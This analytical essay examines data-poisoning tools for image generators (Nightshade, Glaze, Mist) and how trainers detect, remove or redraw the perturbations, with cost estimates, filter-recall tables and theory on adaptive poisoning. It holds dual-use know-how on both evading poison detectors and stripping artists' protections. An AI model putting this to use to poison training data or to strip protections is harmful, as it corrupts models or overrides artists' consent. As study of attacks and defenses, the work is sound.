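Partial cleaning may also be enough. Suppose it removes 80% of each shaded picture's shift toward the wrong concept, and the damage is proportional to what is left. Then 100 cleaned pictures would do as much harm as 20 uncleaned ones, well below the 50 at which Nightshade began to work in its developers' tests. But 1,000 cleaned pictures would do as much harm as 200 uncleaned ones, which was enough to corrupt a concept almost completely. On these assumptions, artists would need five times as many shaded pictures to do the same damage.

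A cleaning method that works for fine-tuning could still fail when training a base model. In the fine-tuning studies, people judged the output by eye, and a copyist can do the same and try another cleaner if the result is bad. A company that trains a base model on hundreds of millions of pictures may discover a damaged concept only after spending a great deal on training. A cleaner could also leave the same error in every shaded picture of a dog, and those errors would add up in training just as the original perturbations did.

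A cleaning model could even make the poison worse if it uses the encoder that Nightshade targets. It might encode a shaded picture of a dog as partly a cat and redraw it with some visible features of a cat. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a trainer would avoid this by cleaning with a model of a different design.

### Cost and picture quality

Subtraction takes little enough computation to use on a whole collection. LightShed already estimates the perturbation during detection, so removal adds only a subtraction for each pixel. Redrawing takes much longer because a large generator has to process the picture, usually in several steps. If one graphics processor could redraw one picture per second, 5 billion pictures would take about 1.4 million processor-hours, more than nine times the figure in the Nightshade paper for training the first Stable Diffusion.

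Paying a company to redraw the pictures could cost even more. Pleimling and colleagues ran GPT-4o on only part of their data in some tests because of its price, even though those datasets contained no more than a thousand pictures. At an assumed price of one cent per picture, cleaning 5 billion pictures would cost $50 million, more than 80 times the Glaze team's estimate for training Stable Diffusion from scratch.

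A trainer would therefore probably run a detector first and redraw only the pictures it flags. If the detector flagged all 500,000 altered pictures in a collection along with 3.75 million clean ones, redrawing all 4.25 million at one picture per second would take about 1,180 processor-hours, less than 1% of the Stable Diffusion figure. But those pictures make up only 0.085% of the collection, and the trainer could delete them without spending any processor time on redrawing. For a common subject such as cars, a trainer has little reason to clean the flagged pictures instead of deleting them.

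Cleaning makes more sense when a large share of the available pictures have been altered. If illustrators have used Nightshade on half of the available griffin pictures, deleting those leaves the model with half as many to learn from. Cleaning also makes more sense for a trainer who specifically wants new professional artwork. In both cases the altered pictures are valuable for their detail, so the damage from redrawing them matters again.

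The damage from cleaning can be larger than the perturbation itself. In the Van Gogh test, the paintings altered with Mist had a PSNR of 25.9 decibels against the originals, and the versions cleaned by FLUX had 19.6, which means that the squared difference was more than four times as large after cleaning. The model fine-tuned on the cleaned paintings still came much closer to Van Gogh's style, because FLUX's changes did not distort what the generator learned the way Mist's did. PSNR is lowered by any change to a pixel, even a harmless one, so it is a poor measure of how useful a picture is for training.

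Pleimling and colleagues also redrew every picture at 512 by 512 pixels, so a trainer who followed their method exactly would lose most of the detail in a large digital painting. When GPT-4o redrew a picture, it sometimes kept the subject but visibly changed how the picture looked. A trainer who cleaned many pictures this way would train the new model partly on GPT-4o's style instead of the artist's.

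## What do detection and purification change about the corruption model?

In theory, poisoning a dataset without seeing it makes the artists' attack only slightly weaker. A trainer's ability to download the same program and study what it does weakens the attack much more. Total-variation contamination, the closest standard model, doesn't include this ability because its learner has only the contaminated data.

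### Does it help a poisoner to see the data?

An oblivious poisoner changes the data distribution before the learner draws its sample, while an adaptive poisoner changes the examples in the sample after the learner has drawn it.

*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple case in which a poisoner gains a great deal by seeing the data first. An algorithm counts the heads in a million coin flips and accepts if the number is divisible by 100. A poisoner who slightly biases the coin beforehand leaves the chance of acceptance near 1%, but one who sees the flips first can force acceptance by turning over at most 50 coins.

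A small change to the algorithm removes this advantage. The learner collects a much longer series, lets the poisoner tamper with it, and then counts heads in a random sample of the flips. The poisoner doesn't know which flips the learner will pick, so it can no longer control the remainder. Blanc and colleagues call this a subsampling filter.

Blanc and colleagues proved that the filter works for every algorithm if the poisoner can only add examples. Huber contamination, its adaptive version and malicious noise are therefore equivalent, as long as the learner can collect more data. For other kinds of corruption, including total-variation contamination and its adaptive counterpart, nasty noise, they proved equivalence only for statistical-query algorithms, which use only averages over the data and need no filter. Gradient descent, the usual way to train an image generator, is close to a statistical-query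 algorithm because each step averages over a batch of examples. They left the general case as a conjecture.

Blanc and Valiant (2024) proved the equivalence in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*. They describe a poisoner by a cost function ρ(*x*, *y*) for changing example *x* into *y*, and require its average over the examples to be at most 1. If ρ is 1/η for every change, the poisoner can change up to a fraction η of the data. If ρ is infinite for a change, the poisoner can't make it.

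Let *f* equal 1 if a model trained on a given sample fails in the way the poisoner wants, and 0 otherwise. The best chances of success are

oblivious: maximum over allowed distributions *D*′ of Pr[ *f*(sample from *D*′) = 1 ]

adaptive: average over clean samples *S* of ( maximum of *f*(*S*′) over allowed changes from *S* to *S*′ )

Suppose a learner trains on *n* examples when it faces the oblivious poisoner. Blanc and Valiant show that the two chances differ by at most ε if, against the adaptive poisoner, the learner collects

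*m* = O( *n*⁴ (ln *d*)² / ε⁴ )

examples and trains on a random *n* of them. Here *d* is the largest number of versions, including the unchanged one, that the poisoner can make of any single example.

This is far too much data for an image generator. For *n* = 100,000, *n*⁴ is 10²⁰. Even with *d* = 2, ε = 0.1 and a hidden constant of 1, a collection of 5 billion pictures would be large enough for a training set of only about 32 pictures. The true requirement may be lower than the formula gives, but some increase is unavoidable. In one task Blanc and Valiant describe, estimating how many different values a distribution can produce, the number of examples needed roughly squares when a poisoner can see the data before deleting some of it. For *n* = 100,000, that is about 10 billion examples.

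They also mention later work on a task with infinitely many possible examples. A learner can solve it with a finite sample if the poisoner is oblivious, but not if the poisoner is adaptive. That exception doesn't apply here because there are only finitely many digital pictures of a fixed size.

Blanc and Valiant conclude that hiding a dataset from an adversary adds little robustness, which implies that a trainer gains little by keeping its list of scraped pictures secret. But their theory compares poisoners who change the same share of the data, and secrecy can increase the number of pictures a poisoner must alter to reach that share. Suppose an update contains 100 griffin pictures drawn from 100,000 on the web. A poisoner who knows which pictures were chosen could corrupt half of them by changing 50 files. Artists who don't know would have to alter 50,000 pictures to corrupt about 50 of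 the 100.

### Why artists fall short of the worst case

The equivalence concerns the most damaging poisoner that the corruption model allows. Under total-variation contamination, that poisoner could replace every dog image with an undisguised cat image, but Nightshade's users can only make the disguised changes that the tool produces.

Blanc and Valiant's framework can express this restriction. Their cost function for label noise sets an infinite price on changing the example and a finite one on changing its label. For artists it would be the other way round:

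ρ( (*x*, *t*), (*x*′, *t*′) ) = 0 if nothing changes, 1/η if *t*′ = *t* and *x*′ is what the tool makes of *x*, and ∞ otherwise

If the tool always makes the same change to a given picture, *d* is 2 and ln *d* is about 0.7. With 100 combinations of version, strength and target, ln *d* is only 4.6. If a poisoner can substitute any picture of 512 by 512 pixels, ln *d* is about 4.4 million. The equivalence also holds for a poisoner who can only choose which pictures to run through Nightshade, so seeing the whole training set would give them little advantage over someone who made the best possible choice in advance.

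More importantly, the restriction lets a learner who knows that every change came from one program try to recognise or undo the changes, which would be impossible if the poisoner could have made any change.

### What the trainer gets by running the tool

A trainer can take pictures that are certainly clean, such as those LAION collected before the tools existed, and run Nightshade on them. Each picture *x* then has an altered partner *K*(*x*), where *K* is the corruption rule. The trainer therefore has two kinds of data:

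- the scraped collection, a sample from the contaminated distribution *Q*, with no sign of which pictures artists altered
- as many pairs (*x*, *K*(*x*)) as it wants to compute, with the altered picture marked in each

In the standard corruption models, the trainer has only the scraped collection. A trainer who also has pairs of clean and poisoned images has labelled examples of the corruption, and can use them to build a detector or a cleaner such as *LightShed*.

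A trainer can make the pairs quickly. The Nightshade paper reports an average of 94 seconds per poisoned picture on one graphics card, so 10,000 pairs would take about 261 hours on one card, or less than three hours on 100. The trainer also doesn't need the program's code. Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze 2.0 using only the public Windows application, without knowing its internal settings, and could still process as many pictures as they needed.

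Glaze's developers at the University of Chicago argue that an attacker would struggle to find the perturbation because it "is different on each art piece". This variation prevents someone from copying the perturbation off one painting and subtracting it from another, but a network that can study thousands of pairs of original and perturbed images could still learn how the perturbation depends on the picture.

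A trainer with a perfect detector also doesn't need to know which artists use the tools or how often. The trainer can judge each picture separately, so the uneven choice of subjects that made Huber contamination a poor fit no longer causes difficulty. An imperfect detector brings back some of that difficulty, especially if its errors cluster in one style of art.

### When every picture is altered

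The difference between arbitrary and known corruption is greatest in fine-tuning. If an illustrator has glazed everything she ever posted, and a copyist has only those pictures, the contamination rate is 100%. Under total-variation contamination at that rate, the copyist's data may be unrelated to her work, so no method can recover her style. Under malicious noise, the limit on the noise rate, ε/(1 + ε), never exceeds one half, so learning becomes impossible well below 100%.

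Anyone who opens the copyist's folder of altered images can still see the artist's paintings. In Hönig and colleagues' tests, noisy upscaling recovered most of the lost quality even though all 18 pictures by each artist had been altered.

Two kinds of corruption can have the same contamination rate but destroy different amounts of information. Suppose a printer replaces every letter of a book with the next one in the alphabet. The text is 100% wrong, but a reader who knows the rule can recover all of it. If the printer instead replaces each letter with a different letter chosen at random, the text is still 100% wrong, but no one can recover it.

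The artists' tools are closer to the cipher. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* takes LightShed's success as a sign that existing perturbations occupy a "relatively low-dimensional, structured subspace" of all possible ones. If every perturbation were a mixture of the same 1,000 known patterns, a trainer could erase those patterns from a 512-by-512-pixel picture and lose only 0.13% of its nearly 800,000 numbers, whatever the mixture. Real perturbations follow the content of each picture, so no fixed list of patterns would cover them, and a cleaning tool has to estimate them with some error.

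Knowledge of the rule is only part of the explanation, however. Pleimling and colleagues assumed that their attacker knew nothing about how a protection worked, and ordinary image editors still removed much of it because the changes were faint. An artist has to keep her picture presentable, so the altered file must still contain nearly everything a viewer would notice, and a model that detects roughly the same features can redraw the picture. The worst-case corruption models ignore both this limit and the trainer's access to the tool. The need for faint changes may be harder for artists to escape than the trainer's access, because customers would dislike a visibly damaged picture even if the tool's developer kept the program secret.

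For Nightshade, nobody has yet tested reversal by training a base model on the cleaned pictures.

### How much poison gets past a filter

A filter that catches most altered pictures multiplies the number that artists have to supply. If *k* poisons must remain after filtering, then

altered pictures needed = *k* / (1 − recall)

The 2% rule from the Nightshade paper gives *k* = 45 for a concept with 2,260 clean pictures. That seems too low for an average concept, so the table also shows *k* = 200, which had a 96% success rate in the model trained from scratch.

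| Recall of the filter | Needed for 45 to remain | Needed for 200 to remain |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45 | 200 |
| 47% (the Nightshade paper's loss and caption filters) | 85 | 377 |
| 90% | 450 | 2,000 |
| 99.98% (LightShed) | 226,000 | 1 million |

The filters that Nightshade's developers tested therefore less than double the number of altered pictures artists need, while a detector trained on the tool's output multiplies it by about 5,000. For a concept with 2,260 clean pictures, artists would then need 226,000 altered ones, or a hundred for every clean one, and the trainer would surely notice.

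The calculation assumes that the filter is equally likely to miss every altered picture, however strong the alteration. In practice it probably misses the faintest ones more often, so artists would need even more altered pictures. The calculation also assumes that the filter keeps all the clean pictures. If it wrongly removed 10% of them, only 2,034 would remain, and the number of altered pictures needed at 47% recall would fall from 85 to 77.

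Artists mostly alter pictures that they would have posted anyway, so the number of pictures of a concept stays fixed. To leave one poison for every 50 clean pictures after filtering, the share they have to alter is

0.02 / (0.02 + 1 − recall)

This comes to 3.6% at 47% recall, 17% at 90% and 99% at 99.98%. At 99.98% recall, a concept with 2,260 pictures would be left with about 23 clean pictures and, on average, less than half of one poisoned picture. The artists would not have taught the model anything false about the concept, but they would have caused the trainer to lose nearly all its pictures of it.

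All these figures assume that the trainer's examples resemble the altered pictures on the web. A small share of unfamiliar pictures matters far more than the detector's error rate on familiar ones. If 5% of the altered pictures come from a version of the tool that the detector misses completely, the number that artists need falls from 226,000 to about 900, even if the detector catches 99.98% of the others.

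### Old pictures and new versions

The artists' tools have changed since their release, Glaze more than Nightshade. Thacker (2023) covered the free beta of Glaze in March 2023 and version 1.0 that June. Softpedia's *Glaze Changelog* (2024) dates a bug fix and a set of improvements to early 2024, and CG Channel's *The Glaze Project releases anti-AI 'style cloaking' tool Glaze 2.0* covers the release that included those improvements. The rest of the table comes from the developers' pages.

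| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Glaze beta | March 2023 | First release |
| Glaze 1.0 | June 2023 | First full version |
| Glaze 1.1.1 | February 2024 | Fixed a bug that left many more visible marks |
| Glaze 2.0 | April 2024 | Stronger against Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and SDXL, with fainter changes |
| Glaze 2.1 | Mid-2024 | More resistant to noisy upscaling |
| Glaze 2.2 | Undated | Support for newer graphics cards |
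| Nightshade 1.0 | January 2024 | First release |
| Nightshade 1.0.2 | April 2024 | Fixed an error on Macs |

A scraped collection contains output from all these versions. In the corruption model, *K* becomes a weighted mixture,

*K* = *w*₁*K*₁ + *w*₂*K*₂ + …

where *wᵥ* is the share of altered pictures that artists made with version *v*. The weights change slowly because old pictures stay online. Suppose artists have posted the same number of shaded pictures every month since January 2024, and the developers release a completely new Nightshade in October 2026. A year later, about 73% of the shaded pictures on the web would still contain the old perturbation.

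An update to the tool helps only pictures that artists process afterwards, but a trainer can run an updated detector or cleaner on every picture they have saved. Pleimling and colleagues observe that the person protecting a picture "has only one chance". The trainer can keep the file and wait for a better cleaner.

Artists can reprocess their old work as new attacks appear, and the University of Chicago expects them to, but it takes time. Spawning's *We tested Glaze art cloaking* reported 20 minutes per picture on a fast laptop, or 167 hours for a portfolio of 500. Spawning runs a competing opt-out service, and its figure may be out of date. One illustrator's post in CG Channel's article reported that Glaze 2.0 took under two minutes per picture on an older graphics card, or about 17 hours for the same portfolio. Reprocessing does not replace copies that others have already saved. It may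 even help a trainer who has both versions, since averaging them weakens whatever differs between their perturbations.

The American Genius quotes the developers' claim that Nightshade "can easily evolve" to keep up with countermeasures. The University of Chicago's download page lists no change to how Nightshade poisons images since the first release. If that list is complete, a detector trained on Nightshade in early 2024 would still recognise its output today.

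### Would secrecy or variety help?

A developer could try to bring the artists' tools closer to the worst case by making their output less predictable. For example, each copy of Nightshade could generate a secret random key and use it to choose the perturbation, as in cryptography, where everyone may know the method but only the user knows the key.

A trainer could still make labelled examples by running the program with thousands of its own random keys. It could then train a detector on the results, which would come from the same distribution as the artists' pictures. The detector would fail only if the perturbations from different keys had almost nothing in common, which is hard to arrange because they all have to shift the image's coordinates in the same few encoders.

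Watermarks can use keys because the owner's software has the key and checks for the matching pattern, but a poison has to work on the trainer's model, which has no key. Even for watermarks, a key gives little protection against removal. PRC, one of the watermarks that Pleimling and colleagues attacked, depends on a secret key, but an image editor can overwrite the pattern without being able to read it.

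Randomness can also weaken the poison. If a random key chose the target concept, artists' pictures of dogs would no longer all push the model toward cats. Keys that varied only the fine pattern would avoid this problem but leave more regularities for a detector to learn.

Using a variety of tools could leave gaps in a detector's coverage. If artists split evenly among ten unrelated programs and a trainer overlooked one, a tenth of the altered pictures would escape detection. But variety has a similar drawback. The ten programs would have to use the same targets to work together, and a trainer could download all ten.

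Frequent updates work only until trainers catch up, which can happen quickly. A trainer with enough graphics cards can download a new version on the day of its release and have 10,000 labelled pairs within hours. It can also delay training until it has updated its detector. Updates may not prevent purification either. Besides their small test of Glaze 2.0, Hönig and colleagues repeated some experiments with a newer version of Mist and found that noisy upscaling still removed the protection easily.

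A more promising step would be to stop distributing Nightshade and offer it only through an invitation-only service like WebGlaze. With a limit of ten pictures a day, a trainer with one account would need nearly three years to collect 10,000 pairs, though one with 100 accounts would need only ten days. The service would need little hardware, since at 94 seconds each a million pictures a year would keep about three graphics cards busy. But keeping the program private wouldn't protect pictures from trainers who redraw everything they suspect, because they don't need examples of the tool's output.

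### Discarding a picture or cleaning it

A trainer who finds a shaded picture can either discard it or clean it and then train on it. Both choices may protect the model, but they affect an artist who objects to training differently. Discarding the picture keeps it out of the model, a "do-not-train" effect that Nightshade's developers welcome. If the trainer cleans it instead, her work goes into the model without her consent. Hanna Foerster, LightShed's first author, told the University of Cambridge that artists who use Nightshade still face this risk.

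| What the trainer does | Error of the model | Artist's work used? | Extra cost to the trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on the altered pictures | High, with enough poison | Yes | Repairs, if it notices the damage |
| Discards them | Low, unless the subject is rare | No | Detection and replacement pictures |
| Cleans them | Low, if cleaning works | Yes | Detection and cleaning |
| Buys a licence for clean versions | Low | Yes, with consent | The fee |

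The standard corruption models can't distinguish most of these outcomes because they score only the learner's error,

error = average over clean examples of loss(*h*)

where *h* is the finished model. The formula contains nothing about which pictures went into *h*. Suppose one trainer discards an artist's 100 shaded paintings of cars and another cleans them and trains on all 100. With millions of other car pictures available, the two models would be almost identical and so would their errors, though one trainer used none of her work and the other used all of it. Subsampling is an extreme example of the same blindness. In Blanc and Valiant's theorem, the learner throws away nearly everything it collected, and whose examples it keeps makes no difference to the result.

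To include the artists' interests, a corruption model would have to record which examples the learner used, and measure at least how many were used without permission and how much the trainer lost by using them. Cleaning is bad for artists on both measures if it takes little computing. If the only safe response to Nightshade is to discard the picture, a trainer who ignores an artist's wishes loses the use of that picture. If cleaning works, she can use the picture and loses only a few seconds of computing time.

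Accurate detection also weakens artists as a group, even if trainers discard every shaded picture they find. Shan told The Markup that his team wanted it to be "very hard to separate" good data from bad on artists' websites, so that companies would have a reason to work with artists. If a trainer can't tell shaded pictures from clean ones, a few hundred shaded pictures make a whole art site risky to scrape, which also protects artists who don't use Nightshade. But a trainer with a good detector can scrape the site, drop the shaded pictures and keep the rest. Nightshade then works as an opt-out for individual pictures, with the advantage over robots.txt that the opt-out is part of the image file.

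The Nightshade paper notes that nobody outside a company can reliably check whether it has respected an opt-out. Likewise, artists can't easily find out whether a company has discarded or cleaned their pictures.
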